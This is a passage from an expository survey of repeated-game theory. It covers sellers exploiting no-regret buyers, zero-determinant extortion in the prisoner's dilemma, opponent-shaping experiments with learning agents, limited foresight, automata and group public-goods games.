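| Buyer's value | Chance in each round | Change in tally when winning is free | Change in tally when winning costs 1 | Stops buying at this value | Total paid |
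|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 50% | +1/4 | −3/4 | After round 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 25% | +1/2 | −1/2 | Never | 1,500 |
| 1 | 25% | +1 | 0 | Never | 1,500 |

The seller collects 4,000, while the best fixed price would earn 3,000, which is also the seller's Stackelberg payoff. Bidding 1 earned the buyer so much in the free rounds that it keeps bidding 1 for thousands of rounds at prices above its value. The buyer still has no regret by the usual measure, because at each value it does at least as well as it would have by never bidding.

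The seller can collect almost the buyer's entire value, 6,000 here, by adding more possible bids, each with its own carefully timed free and expensive periods. Braverman and colleagues prove this for any mean-based buyer in a long enough game, and the seller can use the same scheme for any distribution of the buyer's values.

This kind of exploitation depends on the game. According to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), if one side's gain is always the other's loss, the planner can't get more than the game's value (the average that each side can guarantee itself) plus the learner's regret. A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, so the planner's extra gain per round does too. Selling is different because trade creates value, and the seller can take the buyer's share.

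*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that the best plan against a learner can also be very hard to compute. That difficulty does little to protect the buyer here, because Braverman and colleagues' scheme is explicit and already takes nearly everything.

### Algorithms that protect the buyer

A buyer can partly defend itself by never bidding more than the item is worth. In the same example, the seller can then accept only bids of 1/2 for the first third of the game and bids of 1/4 or 1/2 after that, with winners paying what they bid. In rounds when the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps paying 1/2 until the end, because bidding 1/4 doesn't catch up in the tally before then. The seller collects 3,500, which is less than before but more than a fixed price would earn.

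Braverman and colleagues also give an algorithm that protects the buyer fully, apart from an amount that becomes negligible over a long game. It compares the buyer's results with those of each fixed bid and with those of bidding as if its value were lower. A buyer with a value of 1/2 would then notice that it had stopped bidding after round 8,000 when its value was 1/4, and that it would do better to stop then too. A buyer that could not have gained by acting as if it had another value is much like one with no reason to lie about its value, so the seller can do no better than charge the Myerson price in every round.

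In games without private information, a learner can protect itself by keeping its swap regret low. Swap regret measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played that action. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) credits a 2019 paper by Deng and colleagues with showing that a planner can manipulate mean-based learners but not learners with low swap regret. In games with private information, the learner needs to keep a stronger version of swap regret low.

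*Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) finds that these defences can fail if the learner's private information stays the same throughout the game. A planner can then eventually extract all the gains from any algorithm that meets only the usual no-regret standard, including algorithms that researchers had considered safe. The paper also gives other learning rules for learners who don't know the planner's strategy. But if a buyer with a fixed value plans ahead and doesn't discount future gains, every pricing algorithm collects far less than all the possible gains for at least some values.

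*Mean-based algorithms* (2026) describes the choice of an algorithm as the first move in a leader-follower game, since the learner commits to a rule and the planner responds. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer could ever gain by choosing an exploitable algorithm, which might happen if the seller's response made both sides better off.

There is some evidence of both kinds of buyer in real markets. Amin and colleagues cite a study of search advertising that found bidders acting strategically, at a cost to the seller. Braverman and colleagues cite one that found most bidders on the search engine Bing behaved consistently with no-regret learning. A seller might still be unable to exploit the Bing bidders in this way, because an algorithm can be no-regret without being mean-based.

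## Are learning agents exploited by agents that plan across their learning?

A seller who plans ahead can exploit a buyer who chooses based on past rewards. Similarly, a player in the prisoner's dilemma can exploit an opponent who keeps adjusting its strategy toward whatever has been rewarded, by anticipating those adjustments. The relevant horizon is the number of the learner's adjustments that the planner takes into account, which can be large even if each game is short.

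### A rule that fixes the terms

The simplest version needs no planning during play, only a fixed rule. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, work out such rules for an endless game without discounting. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one of them tells a player, the extorter, to cooperate with these probabilities:

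| What happened in the last round | Extorter's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, the extorter's average payoff exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. If the opponent averages 1.5, the extorter averages 2.5.

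Press and Dyson prove this by making a certain determinant vanish, so these rules are called zero-determinant strategies. A bookkeeping argument gives the same result. Over a long game, the extorter must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. Let a be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, b the share in which only the extorter does, and c the share in which only the opponent does. The extorter stops cooperating after 2/13 of the first kind of round and half of the second, and starts again after 7/26 of the third, so

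4a + 13b = 7c.

The extorter's average payoff exceeds 1 by 2a − b + 4c, and the opponent's exceeds 1 by 2a + 4b − c. The first excess minus three times the second is 7c − 4a − 13b, which is zero, so the extorter's excess is three times the opponent's.

The opponent can choose how much there is to share but can't change the 3-to-1 split.

| How often the opponent cooperates | Extorter's average | Opponent's average |
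|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

An opponent that cooperates in every round is therefore exploited, getting 1.91 instead of 3. A greedier extorter can enforce a ratio of 5 to 1, in which case it gets at most 3.94 and its opponent at most 1.59. As the ratio grows, the extorter's best payoff approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, which was also the patient player's limit in earlier sections. The opponent's best payoff approaches 1, so its incentive to cooperate disappears.

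Other rules of this kind set the opponent's score. If the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the opponent averages exactly 2 whatever it does. Press and Dyson point out that a player could switch slowly between such rules, raising the opponent's score when the opponent behaves as the player wants, and so train it to do almost anything. The player can't set its own score with such a rule.

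### Why an adapting opponent gives in

Press and Dyson contrast a naive learner, which adjusts its strategy to raise its own score, with an opponent that realises the extorter might change its strategy too.

Suppose both players have been defecting for a long time and the naive learner tries cooperating once. It loses 1 point by doing so. The extorter then cooperates with probability 7/26 and, if the learner defects on it, keeps cooperating for an average of two rounds. The learner therefore gets an average of 7/13 of a round of free cooperation, worth about 2.15 points. Because this is more than it lost, the learner cooperates more often. Whenever the learner gains, the extorter gains three times as much.

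In Press and Dyson's simulations of a 5-to-1 extorter, a learner that changed its strategy in small steps to raise its own score always ended up giving the extorter its best possible score. Press and Dyson had no general proof of this. In *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022) credit Chen and Zinger with a proof for a subset of these games and extend it to discounted payoffs. They assume that the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited add up to more than twice the payoff for mutual defection, as 5 and 0 do here.

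An opponent that understands the situation can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both players, in the hope that the extorter will offer better terms. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal works only if the extorter notices and responds. If the extorter has set its rule and "gone to lunch", in Press and Dyson's phrase, the opponent lowers its own payoff by refusing and gains nothing.

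People who face such a rule mostly give in, according to *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015). Participants played against computers that used either an extortionate rule or a generous one, under which the computer never scored more than the participant. They cooperated as often with the extortionate computers as with the generous ones, and more as the game went on. The extortionate computers scored higher than the generous ones, and half of them scored higher than they would have under mutual cooperation. This is some evidence that the naive learner describes how some people behave, although the participants' only alternative to giving in was to hold out against a machine.

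Extortionate strategies do badly against each other. If each side enforces a 3-to-1 split in its own favour, both can only get a payoff of 1. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) shows that extorters therefore don't last in large populations where successful strategies spread. Generous strategies replace them, though extorters can persist in small populations, where beating an immediate opponent matters more. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) also finds that generous strategies succeed in evolving populations.

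### What memory and discounting change

The split in the bookkeeping argument is the same whatever strategy the opponent uses, even one that depends on the last thousand rounds or changes on every move.

Press and Dyson prove more generally that when a player who remembers one round faces an opponent with a longer memory, the opponent can be replaced by one who also remembers one round without changing either player's average score. After each of the four possible outcomes of a round, the replacement cooperates with the same probability as the original opponent did on average in that pairing. The short-memory player responds only to the last outcome, so any further pattern in the opponent's moves has no effect on the average scores.

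Memory can still be useful. The substitute strategy depends on whom the opponent is playing, and a tournament strategy has to do well against many different players, which a longer record helps it tell apart. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), which analyses the largest known collection of strategies for the game, reports that longer-memory strategies can outperform short-memory ones. The theorem also doesn't cover how well a long-memory strategy does against a copy of itself.

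Discounting makes extortion harder. When both players have the same discount factor δ, the first round matters, so an extorter must open by defecting to guarantee its terms, and δ must be high enough. Under the conditions in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017), a 3-to-1 split with these payoffs requires δ ≥ 9/13, or about 0.69, and a 5-to-1 split requires about 0.62. Grim trigger needs only 0.5 to sustain cooperation. A milder extorter needs a higher δ because its opening defection puts the opponent behind, and it has to make up for that by cooperating later. When an extortionate strategy does exist, Miyagawa and colleagues prove that an adapting opponent still ends up cooperating fully, including in the first round.

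Extortion also depends on the opponent's patience. If the extorter uses the rule in the first table and only the opponent discounts future payoffs, always cooperating is the opponent's best reply only if its discount factor is at least about 0.89. A less patient opponent would do better to defect in some rounds, which lowers both players' long-run averages. Extortion therefore works best against an opponent that values the extorter's future cooperation but doesn't consider whether holding out would change the extorter's terms.

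### Training agents to steer learners

Press and Dyson derived their rules by algebra. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that agents can also discover extortion by trial and error if their training rewards them for results over a long enough stretch of the opponent's learning. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

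Both kinds of agent in the experiment use the same small neural network and try to maximise their own payoff, but they differ in how much of the interaction that payoff covers.

| | Naive learner | Learning-aware agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | The current game of 10 rounds | All games so far in a series of 20 |
| What it tries to maximise | Its payoff in the current game | Its total payoff over the series |
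| When it updates its strategy | After every game | After the whole series |

Neither agent discounts future rewards, so the learning-aware agent has a horizon of 200 rounds and its opponent has a horizon of 10. The learning-aware agent isn't told its opponent's learning rule, but it sees the opponent's behaviour change from game to game and is rewarded for changes that raise its own payoff.

Training an agent to plan across a naive learner's updates is difficult because the learner plays 16 copies of each game in parallel and averages over them before updating. A defection in one copy therefore has only a sixteenth of the influence on what the learner learns, but the update affects all 16 games that follow. The training method has to add up these small influences and weigh them correctly against the immediate payoff. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives the current game 16 times too much weight.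 When it was used with the same networks, the whole group ended up defecting.

Learning-aware agents trained only against naive learners learned to extort them. They defected little early in the series, while drawing the naive learner into cooperating, and exploited it towards the end. In a simpler version of the experiment, which used exact payoffs and strategies made up of five probabilities, agents learned to extort even if they started out always defecting.

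Meulemans and colleagues then let two trained extorters learn against each other, and they became cooperative. Two fixed extorters get a payoff of 1 each, but an extortionate rule rewards its opponent for cooperating more. Each extorter therefore gained by making its own rule more cooperative, and as both did so, little extortion was left.

Finally, they trained learning-aware agents in mixed groups, where three quarters of opponents were naive learners and the rest were other learning-aware agents. No agent knew which kind it was facing. The learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other, but in groups without naive learners they ended up defecting. Defecting forever is an equilibrium in such a group, and because agents update only after a whole series, none can see that its behaviour could change the others'. Naive learners break this equilibrium because steering them towards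 cooperation is profitable. Encounters between learning-aware agents then turn the resulting extortion into fair cooperation.

This cooperation did not extend to the naive learners in the same trained groups. The learning-aware agents kept extorting them, even though the naive learners had made the cooperation possible.

An agent can also plan over too many of its opponent's learning steps. In LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), an earlier algorithm, an agent simulates how its own strategy will affect its opponent's next updates. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperate if each simulates only a few steps. With many steps, each treats the other as a naive learner whose strategy it can change a lot, so both try to extort and both score badly. A randomly initialised naive learner cooperated on unfair terms when trained against an agent that had simulated 20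 steps, so the low scores came from two agents trying to extort each other, not from simple defection.

### Learning within a single game

The experiment by Meulemans and colleagues assigns the roles of fast learner and slow planner to different agents. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that one agent can fill both roles. A neural network that reads the whole history of a game can adapt to its opponent during the game without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Such an agent is a naive learner within the game, while its training, which changes the weights between games, can teach it to exploit adaptation in others.

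Each game lasted 100 rounds. An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy made of five random probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they had and needed to infer it from play. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods, a standard one called A2C and another in which the agent predicts how the next 15 rounds will go before choosing. Both led to cooperation between learning agents.

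They then removed one part of the setup at a time. Agents ended up in mutual defection if they never met the random strategies, or if they could see at the start of each game whether they faced a learning agent or a particular fixed strategy. The researchers attribute the loss of cooperation in both cases to agents no longer needing to work out during a game what their opponent was like. This is surprising given Maor and Solan's result, where cooperation depends on players knowing each other's patience. Information about an opponent's type can help players who choose an equilibrium by reasoning, but it can hurt agents whose cooperation depends on having to adapt.

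To check this explanation, the researchers rebuilt the process in steps. They first trained an agent only against random strategies, and it learned to find a good reply to a new opponent within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second learned to extort the first by exploiting how it adapted. When two such extorters trained against each other, each drew the other into cooperating more during the game, and training then reinforced this cooperation.

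The steps worked less cleanly than the summary suggests. Mutual cooperation gave a reward of 1 per round in this game. The extorter trained with the prediction method averaged about 0.9, less than mutual cooperation would have given it, while the one trained with A2C averaged about 1.25. In the last step, the A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first but fell back into defection in some runs. The evidence for cooperation in the full mixed training, which comes from ten runs per method, is stronger than the evidence for each step.

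### Fast and slow learners

Differences in learning speed can matter even when no agent plans. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 naive learners that all play each other and adjust at the same time. Cooperating costs a player 0.5 and gives its partner 1. A strategy consists of reciprocity, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and forgiveness, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. After each round of games, every player shifts its strategy in the direction that would raise its payoff fastest, and its learning rate determines how far it moves.

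If all players have the same learning rate, they end up always defecting. If the rates vary widely around the same average, from 0.01 to 0.39, the population reaches generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that always cooperates after the other player cooperates and, here, also cooperates after half of all defections. Players then earn about 0.499 per round, almost the 0.5 that the game allows.

Cooperating is worthwhile only if the gap between the partner's reciprocity and its forgiveness is above 0.5, because each extra act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and raises it by the size of that gap. Strategies are random at the start, so the average gap is zero, and every player becomes less reciprocal and less forgiving.

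Fast learners quickly become near-defectors, while slow learners who began with high reciprocity still have most of it when defection becomes widespread. Once most of the population defects, a player who still has some forgiveness loses it about 1,000 times as fast as it loses reciprocity, because near-defectors almost never give it any cooperation to reciprocate. The slow learners therefore lose their forgiveness but remain close to tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. When all players learn at the same rate, none keeps as much reciprocity.

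At this stage, every player has almost no forgiveness, and the distribution of reciprocity determines whether the population ends in defection or cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin prove a condition for each outcome. The population ends in universal defection if nobody's reciprocity is above 0.5, or if only a few players are slightly above it. In the condition for cooperation, a player with reciprocity s has a weight of (s − 0.5)(s + 1), which counts for cooperation if positive and against it if negative. A full tit-for-tat player has a weight of +1 and a defector −0.5, so in a population of just these two types, slightly more than a third playing tit-for-tat is enough. Everyone then becomes more reciprocal until all play tit-for-tat.

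The second proof assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum, but it starts to rise along the way. A wide range of populations also meets neither condition, and both simulated populations were in that range when forgiveness first ran out. The population with equal learning rates later met the condition for defection, but the one with varied rates began to forgive before it met the condition for tit-for-tat. So the theorem explains why reciprocity decides the outcome, while the evidence that varied learning rates lead to cooperation comes from simulation.

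Learning rates matter mainly in this early phase. When the researchers gave all players the same low rate after forgiveness had run out, a population that had started with varied rates still became cooperative. A population that had started with equal rates did not become cooperative when it was given varied rates at that point. Variation helps again if something disturbs the generous population. In 500 simulated disturbances of each kind of population, those with varied rates always recovered and those with equal rates never did.

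Wolfe and Plotkin say that a larger set of strategies would include extortionate ones, but their model already includes strategies close to these. With these payoffs, a player that always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates five times out of seven after its partner cooperates, gets three times as much as its partner, whatever the partner does. Many of the slow learners that keep the population from defecting are therefore mild extorters. Similarly, when Hilbe and colleagues removed extorters from their simulations of evolving populations, average payoffs fell, because extorters had helped populations escape from defection before generous strategies took over.

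Small random errors in each update also led a population with equal learning rates to something like generous tit-for-tat, though two noisy learners still ended up defecting. With 10 players, the outcome varied from run to run, but with 1,000, the payoffs and the spread of learning rates almost fully determined it.

### From small games to larger ones

Most of these results come from a game with two actions. The largest test is CleanUp-lite, in which two agents collect apples on a grid of 20 squares. Apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, and each agent can freeze the other for a few steps. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to attack less. But the naive learners earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, so an agent that plans over their learning can exploit them and still leave them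 better off than the likely alternative. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly with each other.

The method was hard to apply even in this game. Naive learners starting from scratch would have needed too many games to become competent, so in the mixed groups the researchers started them as copies of the learning-aware agents. The series was also only five games long. Larger systems may need thousands of updates before their behaviour changes noticeably, and a planner would have to plan beyond all of those updates to profit from steering such a system. Adaptation within a game avoids this problem, which is why Weis and colleagues expect their mechanism to carry over to large models that already adapt to what they read.

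Their networks were tiny by comparison, though, and this may have helped. Every game had exactly 100 rounds, and agents that know when a game ends can use backward induction, reasoning back from the last round. A larger model could do this by counting the rounds. The researchers say that 100 rounds can stand in for an endless game only because the networks are small.

Real agents will also often know whom they are dealing with, for instance when a company's purchasing agent identifies itself. In the experiment, that kind of label was enough to bring back defection. The mechanism also requires agents to remain open to extortion, and developers have good reason to train this vulnerability out of a product that negotiates with strangers. None of the experiments includes agents trained to resist extortion. If the explanation is right, developers who each protect their own agent could remove the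 pressure that makes the agents cooperate.

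## Does seeing further ahead always help?

LOLA agents that simulated many of each other's learning steps scored worse than those that simulated a few. A longer horizon can also lower scores within a single game, where the horizon is lookahead depth.

Thinking one step further ahead leaves a player better off than before only if the other player doesn't do the same. Suppose two equally patient players face ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both plan to defect only in the last round. Each would score 28. If one of them thinks a step further and defects from round nine, it scores 30 and the other scores 25, so their combined score falls by one point. If both defect from round nine, each scores 26. If they keep trying to defect before each other until they defect in every round, each scores 10.

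### When a short view sustains cooperation

*Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) studies two players who alternate moves, with each action staying in force until that player's next turn. Each player forecasts a fixed number of moves after its own and chooses the action with the best discounted payoff over that stretch alone. In equilibrium, the forecasts are correct, including forecasts of what would follow actions the player doesn't take.

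For example, suppose a player gets 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector, and both players have a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose also that each player forecasts only the other's reply and expects the other to copy its move.

| The other player is now | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 3 + 0.9·3 = 5.7 | 4 + 0.9·1 = 4.9 |
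| Defecting | −1 + 0.9·3 = 1.7 | 1 + 0.9·1 = 1.9 |

Each player therefore copies the other, as both expected. If they start by cooperating, they cooperate forever.

If one player also forecasts its own next move, it sees that cooperating after the other defects would restart cooperation. That is worth −1 + 0.9·3 + 0.81·3 = 4.13, compared with 2.71 for defecting, so it forgives. Its threat to punish is therefore no longer credible, and its partner defects. Working through the remaining possibilities leaves permanent defection as the only equilibrium, both for this pair and for two players who each look two moves ahead. With unlimited foresight, grim trigger can sustain cooperation again, so cooperation doesn't steadily rise or fall with depth. The result also depends on the payoffs. With 5 and 0 in place of 4 and −1, permanent defection is the only equilibrium at either of these short depths.

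Players can arrive at correct forecasts by learning. In Jehiel's model, they test several forecasting rules against what happens and lose confidence in those that fail. They also make occasional mistakes, which show them what follows actions they wouldn't otherwise take. As mistakes become very rare, play almost certainly ends up in one of these equilibria.

In Jehiel's 2001 model, players also have a view of what lies beyond their forecast, and this view varies at random with their state of mind. He finds that limited foresight can then lead to constant cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while constant defection, which is always an equilibrium in the standard theory, can't arise. The random view of the distant future must cause the difference, because without it, a player who expects the other to defect no matter what would lose by cooperating, however many rounds it could foresee.

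Short foresight can also survive when players choose how much of it to have. In *Three steps ahead*, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma choose how far in advance they will learn when the game ends, and each has some chance of noticing the other's choice. If that chance is not too close to 0 or 1, a population in which some players look one step ahead and others look three is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers with a different strategy can't spread. It is also the only stable population in which players cooperate fully early on. Being seen to have short foresight can be useful, since a player who doesn't know that the end is near has no reason to defect in anticipation.

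### Machines that can't count and opponents who might be committed

Cooperation can survive a known last round for two other reasons. First, players may be unable to carry out complicated strategies. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman represents a strategy as an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Grim trigger needs two states. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth needs at least ten states, because the machine has to count the rounds.

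Suppose each player in the ten-round game is a machine with at most nine states. If both play grim trigger, each scores 30. A nine-state machine can cooperate for eight rounds and defect in the ninth, but that also scores 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, and defecting earlier scores less. Cooperation in all ten rounds is therefore an equilibrium, even though both players know when the game ends.

Neyman's theorem also covers machines large enough to count the rounds. In a long enough game, there is an equilibrium with payoffs close to full cooperation even if each machine's number of states is the number of rounds raised to any fixed power, such as its square or cube. The players can require each other to follow a long, randomly chosen pattern of moves, and a machine that tracks the pattern has too few states left to count. The result fails if both machines can grow exponentially with the number of rounds,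 since they can then carry out any strategy.

*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* also shows that only one of the two players needs this kind of limit. A player with unlimited computing power can therefore still cooperate with a limited one until near the game's known end. As with the folk theorem, though, some of the possible outcomes favor one player over the other.

In the other explanation, the players are fully rational but uncertain about each other. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, show that doubts about a player's options, motives or behaviour can produce cooperation even when the players know which round is last.

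Suppose a player in the ten-round game thinks its partner will either play grim trigger to the end or always defect. Playing grim trigger scores 30 against a grim-trigger partner and 9 against a defector, while always defecting scores 14 and 10 respectively. Grim trigger is better if the player puts the chance of a grim-trigger partner above 1 in 17, the same threshold as in an endless game with a discount factor of 0.9. A self-interested partner can exploit this uncertainty by cooperating until close to the end. Defecting early would reveal that it is self-interested and end the cooperation, much as accommodating one entrant would ruin the chain-store incumbent's reputation.

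### How cooperation unravels in the laboratory

People cooperate more in longer games, and a common explanation is that they find it hard to reason back from a distant last round. Embrey and colleagues tested this with games of four and eight rounds. Each person played 20 or 30 games against changing partners. In each round, two cooperators got 51 each and two defectors got 39 each. In the easy version, a player who defected on a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the difficult version, the defector got 87 and the cooperator got 5.

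A longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, because a successful partnership brings gains over more rounds, while a cautious player still loses only one round to a bad partner. The researchers measured this with the calculation used above, the minimum chance that a partner plays grim trigger at which grim trigger beats always defecting. They chose payoffs that made this figure the same in the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game.

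| Game | Minimum chance of a grim-trigger partner | Opening cooperation, games 1–15 | Opening cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% |

Opening cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games with the same minimum chance, although one required twice as many steps of backward reasoning. A longer game therefore seems to encourage opening cooperation mainly by making it more valuable.

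In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted a strategy of cooperating up to a chosen round and then defecting rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. Among pairs still cooperating after the opening round, the most common round for cooperation to break down became earlier by about one round for every ten games played. Opening cooperation therefore rose while last-round cooperation fell from 9% to 3%, which helps explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether experience makes people more cooperative.

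In Embrey and colleagues' simulations of longer experience, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game could stay above 80%, although it was still slowly falling. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. When the researchers gave the simulated participants from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, so the payoffs mattered more than who was playing. In the easy eight-round game, the best plan at first was to start defecting in round seven or eight, but by the last game it was to start in round five or six. Many people defected later than this, but they had little reason to change because it lowered their payoffs only slightly.

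The experiment didn't test the theories against each other, but two of its results bear on Kreps and colleagues' explanation. Removing the most cooperative participants from the simulations sped up the unravelling only a little, and people's beliefs about their partners changed a lot from game to game, a change the 1982 model doesn't include. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants what they expected their partners to do. Their answers were generally accurate, and they expected play to develop differently in games with a known end than in games without one.

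Agents with limited foresight can still make accurate short-term forecasts. *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) finds that people look only a limited way ahead and attach a value to each position in the game, such as when both players have just cooperated. These values are consistent with a dislike of unequal payoffs.

### Exploiting an opponent who looks only a few moves ahead

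Chess programs also search a limited number of moves and then score the positions they reach. In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) work out how a fully rational player should play against an opponent who searches this way in games with hidden information, such as poker. The opponent knows how the rational player will act within the moves it searches, but relies on its scores for everything after that.

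To exploit such an opponent, the rational player must know the opponent's scores. If the player gets them wrong, the opponent may be able to exploit the player instead. Kroer and Sandholm think this risk is small with myopic opponents such as fare dodgers, who are unlikely to design a strategy around the inspectors' mistakes.

Even with this knowledge, finding the best plan can be hard. Kroer and Sandholm give efficient methods for an opponent who looks one move ahead, faces no hidden information, and breaks ties by a fixed rule or to the exploiter's disadvantage. If any of these conditions fails, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Surprisingly, an opponent who breaks ties in the exploiter's favour is harder to plan against than one who breaks them against the exploiter. Their general method took seconds on a poker game with 199 positions but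 didn't finish within two hours on one with 1,935.

In a test using Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting, a player with limited lookahead scored each position by its exact equilibrium value. As the second player, it lost more than it should have to an opponent trying to exploit it when it looked one move ahead, but not when it looked two. A player looking one move ahead judges a raise by how an equilibrium opponent would reply, but the exploiter can reply differently. A player looking two moves ahead considers the opponent's actual reply, which ends the hand.

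The exploiter's winnings rose steadily as Kroer and Sandholm added random errors to the scores. In the larger poker game, looking two moves ahead was much better than looking one move ahead when the scores were accurate, but about the same when they were very noisy. Looking further ahead made the most difference in a version where the scores of finished hands were exact and errors grew with distance from the end. It therefore helps most when it reaches positions that the player can judge more accurately.

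A limited player can also protect itself without searching to the end of the game. Kroer and Sandholm describe search methods that let each player choose among several ways of continuing once the search stops, so the searching player doesn't rely on one prediction of later play. This was the key technique in Pluribus, the first superhuman program for poker with more than two players.

Larger automata have little advantage in some games. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. An automaton with 50 states can repeat a random pattern of 50 coin flips. An opponent needs on the order of 2⁵⁰ states, or about a thousand trillion, to beat every such pattern in the long run. Neyman reports a general theorem by the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a larger automaton gains a lasting advantage only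 if it is exponentially larger.

### Patience as computing time

Thinking ahead also takes time. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) multiplies a player's payoff by a discount factor for every step its computer takes before it acts. Suppose a payoff loses half its value after one second for both players, but one computer does a million steps per second and the other a trillion. Measured in steps, the player with the faster computer is more patient, with an effective horizon of about 1.4 trillion steps rather than 1.4 million.

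More computing can also be wasteful. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the one who names the larger wins a prize. This game normally has no equilibrium, since either player could always name a larger number. If computing time reduces the players' payoffs, there is an equilibrium, but both players spend so long producing huge numbers that the prize is worth almost nothing to them.

In Fortnow and Santhanam's main example, Alice sends Bob a whole number and he tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser 1, before discounting. Ordinary game theory predicts that Bob always wins, since any number can be factored with enough time. But computer scientists believe there is no fast way to factor large numbers.

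With discounting, Alice can choose a random number that she barely has time to write out before her payoff starts to shrink. If her effective horizon is a million steps, the number might have about 50,000 binary digits. Suppose Bob's effective horizon is the square of hers, a trillion steps. If factoring is as hard as most researchers believe, he still can't expect to factor the number in time, so he gives up at once and takes 1. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that, as computers get faster, this outcome is an equilibrium if factoring is hard for typical numbers, even if Bob's horizon is a large fixed power of Alice's. If factoring is easy and Bob's advantage is large enough, he wins in every equilibrium.

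The result depends on what counts as computing time. If Bob can choose a new program for each generation of computers, he can build in a table of every number Alice might send and its factors. The table would be enormous, but only the time Bob takes to look up an answer counts as computing time, so he wins even if factoring is hard.

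## What changes in groups, and when members come and go?

When one of two players defects, the other can punish it without hurting anyone else. This is harder in a group that shares a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. The usual punishment there is to stop contributing, and that also hurts the innocent members. One impatient member can therefore end cooperation for the whole group.

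### One impatient member

Suppose four people get 10 points each per round and choose how many to put into a common pool, which is doubled and divided equally. Each gets 20 if everyone contributes everything, and 10 if nobody contributes. A member who keeps their 10 while the others contribute everything gets 25. Under grim trigger, each member needs a discount factor of at least 1/3 to keep contributing everything.

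If three members have a discount factor of 0.6 and the fourth has one of 0.2, the fourth gets 20 from contributing forever but 0.8·25 + 0.2·10 = 22 from holding back. If the group's rule is that everyone contributes in full or no one does, all four end up with 10.

The group can fix this by asking the impatient member for less. In this game, a member will keep making its contribution as long as that contribution is no more than δ times the others' combined contribution. The other three put in 30, so the fourth will put in up to 6. The table shows the most the group can sustain as more members become impatient, if each member's contribution stays the same from round to round.

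| Members at 0.2 | Each patient member puts in | Each impatient member puts in | Patient payoff | Impatient payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 20 | – |
| One | 10 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Two | 10 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In a group of four, cooperation shrinks when a second member is impatient and vanishes when a third is. Under the contribution rule, a member will supply at most δ/(1 + δ) of the pool, which is one sixth for an impatient member (δ = 0.2) and three eighths for a patient one (δ = 0.6). With three impatient members and one patient one, these maximum shares add up to only seven eighths, so no pool of any size satisfies all four.

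### Mixed patience and group size

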